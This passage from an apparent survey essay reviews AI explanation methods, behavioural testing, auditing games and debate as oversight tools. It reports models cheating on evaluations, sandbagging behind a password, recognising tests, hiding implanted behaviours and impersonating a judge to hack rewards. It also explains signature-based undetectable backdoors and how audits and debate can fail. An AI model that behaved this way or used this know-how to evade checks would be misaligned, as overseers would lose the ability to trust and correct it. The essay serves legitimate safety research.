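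The negative score is calculated correctly, since people with debts get fewer loans on average under this rule. But it would mislead an applicant who took it to mean that paying off the debts would help. Huang and Marques-Silva found their cases by listing every possible function of a few features, which becomes impractical with more features. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the result to arbitrarily many functions of yes-or-no features.

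Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Suppose an auditor uses only the attribution to judge whether a small rise in an applicant's income would raise or lower a model's output. Let a be the auditor's worst-case chance of being right when the output would rise, and b the worst-case chance when it would fall. They showed that a + b ≤ 1, a limit that tossing a coin already reaches, with 0.5 for each.

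The theorem covers any attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some set of reference examples. It is linear if, when the model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. The theorem therefore covers SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a popular white-box method, but not LIME.

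The proof works because the scores depend on how the model behaves far from the applicant. Bilodeau and colleagues show that any behaviour near the applicant can be combined with any score by adjusting the model's outputs elsewhere. A model whose output rises with income can therefore have exactly the same score as one whose output falls with income. The proof requires a class of models flexible enough to allow such adjustments, which ordinary neural networks satisfy.

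The methods might work better on real networks than on these constructions, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested them on networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. They checked whether attributions could predict which direction a feature moved the output and whether the feature had much effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

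### Explanations that disagree

A user who doubts one explanation might check it against another method. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen them disagree. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a recurrent network that sorted news stories by topic, most pairs of methods placed fewer than one in ten of their top 11 words at the same rank.

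On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked patches of the image in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90. When the two methods disagree, neither is necessarily wrong, because a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value measure different things. But users still need a way to choose between them. Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations, and in 86 per cent of responses the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide.

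LIME can also give different explanations of the same prediction, because each run deletes a different random selection of words. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) describes this and other sources of uncertainty in LIME's scores. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the many attempts to improve the method, still lists instability among LIME's problems.

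### Do explanations improve people's decisions?

An imperfect explanation could still be useful if it helped people notice a model's mistakes, as it did with the wolves and huskies. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested this in more realistic work. Their 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, reviewed cases such as card transactions and loan applications. They always saw the model's risk score, and sometimes also saw an explanation based on one of eight versions of the Shapley value. Over 3,735 reviews, no version improved their performance, but the explanations consistently made them more confident.

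Kumar and colleagues summarise earlier studies that had similar findings. Kaur and colleagues (2020) found that many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for release. Weerts and colleagues (2019) found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a prediction was correct.

The husky study may have gone better because the classifier had a single fault that anyone could recognise once LIME highlighted it. A fraud analyst who learns that the amount and time of a payment raised its score still has to work out whether the payment is fraudulent. If safety reviewers reacted as these participants did, explanations could make them more willing to approve a dangerous system without making them better at recognising one.

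### Attempts to repair the methods

Defenders of attribution methods have several replies, most of which give up some generality. One is to choose the reference examples more carefully. For example, a bank could explain a refusal by comparing the applicant with people it approved instead of with everyone. This makes the question clearer, but Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that no version of the Shapley value was best on every technical measure. Bilodeau and colleagues add that users can't know the right reference in advance without detailed knowledge of the data and the model.

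Another reply is to calculate the scores without sampling, so that they no longer vary from run to run. TreeSHAP does this quickly for models made of decision trees by using the structure of the trees, so it doesn't work on a neural network. It also doesn't address Huang and Marques-Silva's objection, which concerns exact values.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats explanations as one of several checks and proposes training models so that explanation methods disagree less about them. However, an outside auditor can't retrain the model, and two methods that agree may both be wrong.

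A more promising reply is to ask narrower questions. For instance, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses attributions as the input to a specific fairness test and finds SHAP more stable than LIME for this purpose. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that once the question is precise enough, querying the model directly may be better. For example, an auditor might want to know whether changing a feature by up to 5 per cent can change the output by more than 1 per cent. If the output never changes faster than the input, then according to Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, five random queries would detect such an effect about 92 per cent of the time and never raise a false alarm. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, reaching about 20,000 for ten features together.

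### Use today, and on language models

People still use these methods despite the criticisms. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 specialists who work on explaining language software. The most common methods were SHAP, used by eight, and LIME, used by seven, but 11 of the 15 said their methods didn't meet their needs. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) reports that 39 of 56 scientific papers that used explanations to form hypotheses relied on SHAP. That share is probably too high, because "SHAP" was one of the search terms used to find the papers. Even in the narrow field of predicting start-up success, *Deconstructing the Crystal Ball* (2025) describes SHAP as the new mainstream technique.

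Most work on explanation methods built for any model concerns models that output a category or a number. People whom Dhaini and colleagues interviewed between December 2023 and September 2024 said the usual methods were infeasible for large language models because of the models' size and complexity. The number of possible sets of features is a large part of the problem. A 200-token prompt has 2²⁰⁰ subsets, far too many to run, and running even a small sample on a large model takes a lot of computation.

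Researchers have adapted the methods by scoring larger pieces of text. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) presents FeatureSHAP, which might group those 200 tokens into eight meaningful parts, reducing the number of subsets to 256. *Shapley in Context* (2026) applies Shapley values to a language model that rates the risks companies disclose in their annual reports. A typical report has five sections on risk, so 32 runs of the model are enough, but a score for a whole section can't show which sentence in it mattered. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives some theoretical support for grouping. It proves that ordinary attributions can fail on very simple functions when features are correlated, but that scores for groups of features can succeed.

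Another difficulty is that Shapley's conditions assume the same input always produces the same output, but language models are usually set to choose words partly at random. *llmSHAP* (2025) points out that the guarantees may not hold in that case. The user also has to turn each answer into a number before dividing it among the features. FeatureSHAP does this with a component that compares answers, and FeatureSHAP's running time depends heavily on how that component works.

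### Still running and still useful

LIME and SHAP require only that people can run the model on inputs of their choosing, which is still possible. With some adaptation, methods that explained decision trees in 2016 now produce scores for language models. But a method can still run on new models when its results no longer help with safety. Attribution identifies the parts of the input that affected an output. This suited the husky classifier, whose fault was its reliance on snow, but it is less suited to a system whose fault would show up whatever the input.

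Suppose a chatbot has a 90 per cent chance of flattering its user, whatever the user writes. Its output with no features known, v(∅), is then 0.9. Adding features never changes this, so every feature gets a score of zero. The explanation is correct, since nothing in the input caused the flattery, but the tendency appears only in the baseline. A system that always tried to mislead its operators would pose the same problem.

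Even when the input does matter, attribution reveals little about the model's intent. Suppose a model in OpenAI's test with a broken search tool tells the user that the search worked. A high attribution score for the tool's error message would show that the message affected the answer, but not whether the model was confused by it or understood it and decided to lie.

Attribution is more useful for investigating an incident probably caused by something in the input. If an AI agent reads 20 web pages and then deletes a customer's files, scoring each page's influence could lead investigators to one that contained a hidden instruction. They could then rerun the agent several times without that page. If the agent stopped deleting files, that would be better evidence than the score. Both methods require only the ability to run the system.

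## How much can tests of behaviour show without access to the internals?

Rerunning an agent without a suspicious web page is a simple behavioural test. The tester changes the situation, records what the system does and makes no claim about why. LIME and SHAP also involve changing the input, but they use the results to explain the output, and most of their problems come from that explanation.

Behavioural testing is the easiest way to prepare for an unknown architecture. A laboratory that had written a thousand test scenarios for a transformer could run them on Mamba or a diffusion model as soon as the model was available. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which discusses what access auditors need, calls black-box audits "agnostic to the inner workings" of a system and treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It adds that the results reflect how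 the system would behave in practice, because the auditor observes the behaviour directly. That is true only if the system behaves the same way in use as in tests, and only for the situations the tests cover.

### What a clean record rules out

If a system fails in a fraction p of its uses, the chance that it passes all n independent test runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 0.05 when p is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the failure rate were higher than 3/n, the tests would have produced at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time.

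After 10,000 runs without a failure, this upper bound on the failure rate is 0.0003. A chatbot that people use a billion times could therefore still fail 300,000 times. To bring the bound down to one failure in a billion uses, testers would need about three billion runs without a failure.

The bound holds for any architecture, but it assumes the test runs are a random sample of real use. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box without some further assumption. Random sampling is a hard assumption to meet, because testers rarely know what users will ask next year.

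Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to get more information out of each test by estimating the probability that a query would produce a harmful answer, rather than only recording whether it did. This probability can be above zero even if the model refuses almost every time. It can therefore differ between queries that were all refused, and the highest values show how close the model came to failing.

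Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare events, suggests that these highest values follow a regular pattern. The method converts each probability p to a score ψ = −log(−log p) and keeps the ten highest scores. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b for high scores. Fitting a and b to the ten scores and setting S to 1/n gives a forecast of the worst query's score among n queries.

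For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one in 10⁸ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has halved, and the straight line implies that it will halve with each further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast is therefore one in 100 for the worst of 10,000 queries and one in 10 for the worst of 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72 per cent of forecasts for the worst query were that close, and 34 per cent were too low. A simpler method that fitted a normal curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low 72 per cent of the time. *Estimating Tail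 Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also uses extreme value theory to forecast the risk from queries that testers haven't seen.

This is a large improvement on counting failures, but it still assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source. Most of the experiments also relied on the probabilities the model assigned to its words, which many outside testers can't see. Testers could estimate p by running each query many times instead, but that is expensive. And the method can only extend a trend that already appears in the test. If a failure has a separate trigger and no test query comes near it, the ten highest scores will contain no sign of it. (Some researchers hope to avoid sampling altogether by calculating rare failure rates from a network's structure.)

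### Behaviour that no feasible test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest developer can give a classifier a trigger that no feasible black-box test will find. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing it very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested.

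The proof uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. In simplified form, if h is an honest classifier that outputs 1 or −1, the company delivers a classifier h̃ that works as follows:

h̃(x) = −h(x) if x contains a valid signature, and h̃(x) = h(x) otherwise.

The company can hide a signature in any application. An auditor without the key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored classifier h̃ differs from the honest classifier h. So h̃ is as accurate as h on ordinary applications, and even a billion clean test runs would not reveal the backdoor.

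The result applies to any classifier, whatever its architecture. It assumes that the auditor has limited computing power and can only query the classifier, and that nobody can forge signatures efficiently, a standard assumption in cryptography. An auditor who could read the weights might notice the part that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues describe other backdoors that would stay hidden even from an auditor who inspected all the weights and training data, but they prove this only for models built on random features and for a type of network with one hidden layer. Whether anyone could do the same to a large modern network is an open question.

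The theorem concerns a malicious trainer and isn't evidence that ordinary training would produce such a trigger. But it does rule out a black-box test that works on every possible system. A company that buys a model from a developer it doesn't trust is in the same position as the bank, and might do better to disable a possible backdoor than to look for one. Goldwasser and colleagues show that adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor if the user knows roughly how large the triggering changes are. A little further training may not help, since the signature backdoor can be built to survive it.

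### Models that recognise tests

A model can also behave differently in tests without anyone having planned it, if it can tell them from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability by showing 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use to 12 models, then asking each model up to five yes-or-no questions about where a transcript came from. The models ranked a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one between 76 and 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older models.

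These scores measure what a model can recognise when asked, and they depend on it answering honestly. Models also mention unprompted that they might be in a test. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of voiced awareness rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of one leading model's alignment because the model voiced such awareness too often for the results to be reliable. Using probes trained on the activations of six models, the same paper found that all six internally distinguished tests from real use.

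Evidence is mixed on whether models that recognise a test behave differently because of it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues from 2025, in which only five of 25 models showed a compliance gap above 1 per cent. It also cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that voiced awareness had little effect on behaviour. But Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which altering the activations associated with awareness changed the models' safety-related behaviour. Those experiments required white-box access. A tester with only black-box access can make scenarios more realistic, but can't easily check whether the model still recognises them as tests.

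METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, encountered a related problem in its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task ruled out. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

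| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR had complete records of what the model did, but the estimates still differed by a factor of more than 20, and METR considers none of them robust. It relied on OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend in AI progress to judge whether the model was dangerously capable.

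METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was obvious, since a developer that catches open cheating may also catch something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to evade detection. METR doesn't think traditional testing before release can settle whether such a model behaves better or hides its misbehaviour, because doing so requires deep access to internal systems.

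### What more access makes possible

Casper and colleagues compare what auditors can do with different kinds of access. With black-box access, they can run standard tests and search for inputs that cause failures. Seeing the probabilities behind each output makes this search easier. White-box access lets them use gradients to find inputs that cause failures much more efficiently. They can also alter activations, study internal representations, and train the model further to see whether hidden abilities emerge. Information about the system's development, such as its training data and internal test results, can help them decide where to look.

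One of their examples is a chatbot that might adjust its answers to suit a user's politics. Black-box tests can only collect examples in which it didn't. An auditor with white-box access could try to fit a probe that predicts, from the model's internals, whether the user had claimed to be liberal or conservative. If no probe could do this, the model would lack the information it needs to adjust its answers. That would be stronger evidence than any number of good answers, although in practice an auditor can only show that the probes they tried didn't work.

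### What auditors find in practice

Researchers compare these methods through auditing games, in which one team trains a model with a known flaw and another team tries to find it. In a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, four teams investigated a language model trained to conceal that it was pursuing high scores by illegitimate means, and three of them discovered this objective. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single AI agent given the same task succeeded in 13 per cent of attempts, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents in 42 per cent. Interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data were key to finding the objective. However, Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, so the success rates may be too high.

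Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a harder game to test whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which means concealing an ability during a test. The auditors received five models, two of which performed worse than they could unless the input contained a secret password. The other three were harmless, though two had odd habits such as switching languages. In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes to detect deception. They classified only one model correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and judged only Cedar, which was sandbagging, fit for release.

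The auditors had relied mainly on black-box methods, which the other team had prepared carefully to defeat. The probes did indicate deception in one of the sandbagging models, and the auditors would have done somewhat better if they had trusted the probes. But the probes also gave false alarms on the odd habits, and the auditors couldn't tell which signals to believe.

In the second phase, the auditors had 80 more person-hours and could train the models. They exposed Cedar by training it on a single correct answer to a test question, which made its scores rise sharply. They also correctly judged one model harmless. However, they lost confidence in their correct verdict on Oak, the other sandbagging model, and ended with two of five verdicts right. They had run out of time to train Oak on the task where it was underperforming. The researchers did this afterwards, and it revealed Oak's full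 ability too. Training sometimes improved harmless models as well, so Taylor and colleagues consider it better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

The game had only two sandbagging models and one team of auditors, so the exact scores mean little. The rules also favoured white-box methods, because the other team wasn't allowed to train its models directly against those methods. That team built the flaws in on purpose, so the models could sandbag without writing out a plan that a chain-of-thought monitor might have caught.

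Much of the difficulty seems to come from concealment. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a human working with an auditing agent investigated five models, three of which Anthropic researchers had trained to openly sabotage the company. They identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models.

### Where white-box tools did not help

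In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools on a larger scale. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess to it. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. When the agent could use only ordinary chat, one of its guesses was right in 35.5 per cent of runs.

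The three best tools were all black-box. In each, a second AI model wrote many varied prompts and returned the target's responses to the agent. The best tool had the target continue plain text outside the usual chat format, and its success rate was 58.0 per cent. The second had the target write the user's next message (53.2 per cent), and the third supplied the first words of the target's answer (51.6 per cent).

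White-box tools helped with some models and hurt with others. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On models with the stronger kind, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Steering models toward honesty reduced the overall success rate to 22.3 per cent, partly because the models then admitted to faults they didn't have.

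One of the hidden behaviours was opposition to AI regulation. In one model with this behaviour, the agent identified it in one of 16 runs with chat alone, in eight with sparse autoencoders, and in 15 with two of the black-box tools. Another pair of models praised everything Anthropic researchers did and treated other people normally. No white-box tool helped the agent find this. When the agent had the models write user messages, they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 on the other.

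Some of these failures occurred because the agent didn't follow up on the evidence it had. In a model that cheated on impossible coding problems, sparse autoencoders found features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about code. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may make better use of such evidence.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether white-box tools tell an auditor anything it couldn't learn by asking the model. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, such as approving a request if logging is off and the risk is high. Some models gave true explanations of their decisions, some gave false ones, and the rest weren't trained to explain themselves. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. The table shows the percentage it predicted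 correctly. Guessing would score about 50%.

| What the auditor had besides ten decisions | No trained explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching (a gradient-based method) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
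| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the model to explain itself worked best when it answered truthfully and did harm when it didn't. Gradient-based methods helped in every case, though only by a few points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that gradients mostly reflected whether a piece of information affected the decision, which is what the auditor needed to know. They also found that the other tools carried very little of that signal.

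They also prove a limit on how much any tool can improve an auditor's predictions of a model's decisions. Let D be the decisions the auditor has seen, V the model's explanation, X a new case, Y the model's decision on X, and W the tool's output. The tool can raise the best possible accuracy by at most √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)), where I(Y; W | D, V, X) is the information W adds about Y once D, V and X are known. Even a tool that looks impressive adds nothing if the auditor could have learned the same thing by asking the model.

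All these experiments relied on implanted flaws. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results can vary greatly with how researchers implant the flaws, and that the tools may help less with behaviours that arise naturally.

### Which tools would survive a new design?

Some black-box tools are more general than others. The best ones in *AuditBench* rely on the target being trained to continue text, so they would probably work on Mamba but would have no obvious equivalent for a system built around a world model, like LeCun's.

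Some white-box tools, however, need only a network trained by gradient descent. Two examples are gradient-based attribution and further training, which were among the more successful methods in the comparisons above. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) also reports that light training on a small, fixed set of examples can bring out hidden behaviours even when the auditor doesn't know what triggers them. Nobody has yet compared this method with other auditing methods, and the tests were on language models.

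Even portable tools need a standard of comparison. Taylor and colleagues gave their auditors a weaker model known to be harmless, so the auditors could see what unintentional mistakes looked like. There may be no such model for the first system of a new design, and nobody will know how often a probe gives false alarms on that system.

For auditors, getting access to a model's internals may be a bigger obstacle than the model's architecture. Developers worry that white-box audits could leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses on the developer's servers without copying the weights, or having them work on site, as nuclear inspectors do.

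If a new architecture arrived, testers could run their existing scenarios immediately and start training experiments as soon as the developer allowed it. Probes would take longer because someone would have to collect labelled examples and measure the false alarms. Sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis would probably take longest to rebuild, but *Pando* and *AuditBench* suggest that auditors would lose the least by waiting for them.

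## Can oversight work on a system more able than its overseer?

Auditors who uncovered a hidden behaviour in these games could see that it was bad, but people may not be able to judge a more capable system's behaviour. If an AI submits a long proof or 50,000 lines of unfamiliar code, they may be unable to tell whether the work is sound, even with a complete record of what the system did. Developers would then reward some bad work during training. Researchers call work on this problem scalable oversight. They want capability-agnostic methods, which work however capable the system is, and debate is the one they have developed furthest.

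### The rules of the game

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems, which can be copies of one model, answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most useful true information, and training rewards the winner. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks, and the judge then has to settle just that last point.

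The debate proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a debater does best by telling the truth, even when the judge could not have found the answer alone. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where a novice can't evaluate a master's moves but can count the score at the end. They also stress that debate places no restriction on the structure of the agents, which is why it interests people who don't know what architecture to expect.

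### A million steps in 20 rounds

Suppose Alice reports the result of a calculation with a million steps, and the judge has time to check only one. Alice also states the value she had reached after step 500,000. If her final result is wrong, at least one half contains an error. Bob picks the half he disputes, Alice states the value in the middle of that half, and they repeat the process. Because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, 20 rounds leave a single step for the judge to check. If Alice was honest, that step is correct whichever halves Bob picked.

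Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they require, to show which questions a judge can settle this way. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If one system proposes an answer x to a question q, the judge can settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), where ∃x means "there is an x". If an opponent may reply with y, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where ∀y means "for every y". Each further statement adds another ∃ or ∀, in alternation.

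Debate can settle every problem in PSPACE with a polynomial number of statements. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Finding perfect play in Go with a limit on turns is one such problem. The theorem assumes that both debaters always find the best statement, whatever computing power that requires. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect practical systems to solve all of PSPACE.

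The judge also needs to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) considered a calculation made of s logic gates, each with two inputs. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob points to one he says is wrong. The judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits, which cover the gate's location, output and two inputs. For a million gates, that is about 23 bits. This proof also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

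### Flaws that neither side can find

Bob can choose the right half only if he can tell where the error is. He can check a calculation by rerunning the steps, but he may have no such way to check other arguments. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal flaw that is very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

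Prime numbers provide a simple example. Let x be the product of two enormous primes, and suppose Alice claims that x is itself prime. A fast test shows both debaters that she is wrong. Alice then divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that each one contains no factor of x. Bob can say that there is a mistake somewhere, but to identify the false claim he would have to find a factor, and nobody knows a practical way to do that for numbers this large.

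Barnes and Christiano doubt that this exact trick would fool a judge, because Bob could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing for them. They worried more that people debating physics questions could construct similar arguments that looked like honest ones. A dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong, then argues from it. After many repetitions, the debater has many plausible false claims to build on.

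A dishonest critic can exploit the same uncertainty by claiming that a long, correct argument must contain an error somewhere. The judge sees nearly the same thing in both cases, since almost every step anyone checks is correct. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust only arguments that are short enough to search for a flaw or robust enough to hold up despite a few flaws. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the guarantee shrinks from PSPACE to the complexity class MA, in which the answers have proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time using random numbers. The same problem affects iterated amplification, a related method that breaks questions into smaller ones.

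### Writing everything out, or estimating the risk

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) responded with doubly-efficient debate. They proved that an honest debater can win using polynomial computation, even against an opponent with exponentially more. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) explains that the method is "doubly" efficient because the judge also does little work and consults human judgement only a few times relative to the size of the problem.

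The drawback is that Alice must write out her whole argument in steps a human could check, so that she can't rely on vague claims. For a piece of software, she would have to document how and why every part works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written-out argument can be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short. The debaters would then have to go back to exploring only part of the argument, which makes obfuscation possible again.

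*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of debate in which Bob doesn't need to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that subclaim. She gains points if she is right, and more points the further off Bob was. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

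Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is only 10 percentage points off and she no longer gains much from obfuscation.

However, Bob could use the same tactic against honest arguments by doubting everything a little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. If each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must have at most a ρε probability of changing, so a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. In their example, an argument claims that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. A proof with 100 steps that must all hold has a ρ of 100, because a 1 per cent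 chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to be false.

Under these conditions, if Alice, the prover, is honest and can answer all of her own subclaims, she gets an average score of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on nearly all questions, where d is the number of levels in the argument. Whatever Alice does, Bob can hold her average to at most P/ρ^(d+1) + η, where P is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a margin that Bob can shrink with more computation. Alice therefore has an incentive to answer correctly. If no stable argument exists, Bob can still defeat false claims, but the judge may also reject true ones, which makes the method less useful but not less safe.

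The guarantee holds on average over a set of questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one. Bob's computation must also scale with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 32,768 for five subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the proof is practical only if Alice divides each claim into a few parts. An earlier version of the paper had an error in the main theorem, which three of its authors corrected by changing the definition of stability.

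### Experiments with weaker judges

In many early successes of debate, the debaters had information the judge lacked. Irving and colleagues let two agents reveal six pixels of a handwritten digit to a simple classifier, and its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent. Such results may show only that debate passes on information well. When the judge can see everything the debaters can, the benefits have been less consistent.

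*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of language models on programming problems and logic puzzles. In debate, a stronger model proposed an answer, a second copy of it criticised the answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The paper compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer argues for its answer without a critic. Debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. It made no significant difference in the other two pairs, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognising correct answers and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it.

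A single critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. In theory, the method's power comes from many rounds, so these experiments barely tested what would matter most in overseeing a far more capable system.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) studied human judges as well. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. This gain is less impressive than it looks, because guessing would have raised accuracy to about 50 per cent. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet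 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a fall that was not statistically significant.

These studies used debate only to judge answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used it to train a model from Google's Gemini family on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. When the judge scored each solution alone, without a critic, the model learned to exploit it. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of the model's solutions contained remarks impersonating the judge or a critic. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell. With a critic that earned points when the solution lost, accuracy reached 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level. When the model was trained on the true answers, accuracy reached 77.3 per cent.

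The stability matters more than the two extra points because, on tasks without known answers, developers wouldn't know when to stop training. But the result depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote at length and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

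With an even weaker judge, the critic invented quotations and the judge often accepted them as real. Adding a rebuttal from the solver helped in this setting, which is some evidence that extra rounds are useful when the judge is weak.

### Success across a gap in ability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as the gap widens. They had language models of differing ability play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat oversight. Every model received one Elo rating, a score borrowed from chess, for each role. An overseer rated E_G beats an opponent rated E_H with probability

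p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

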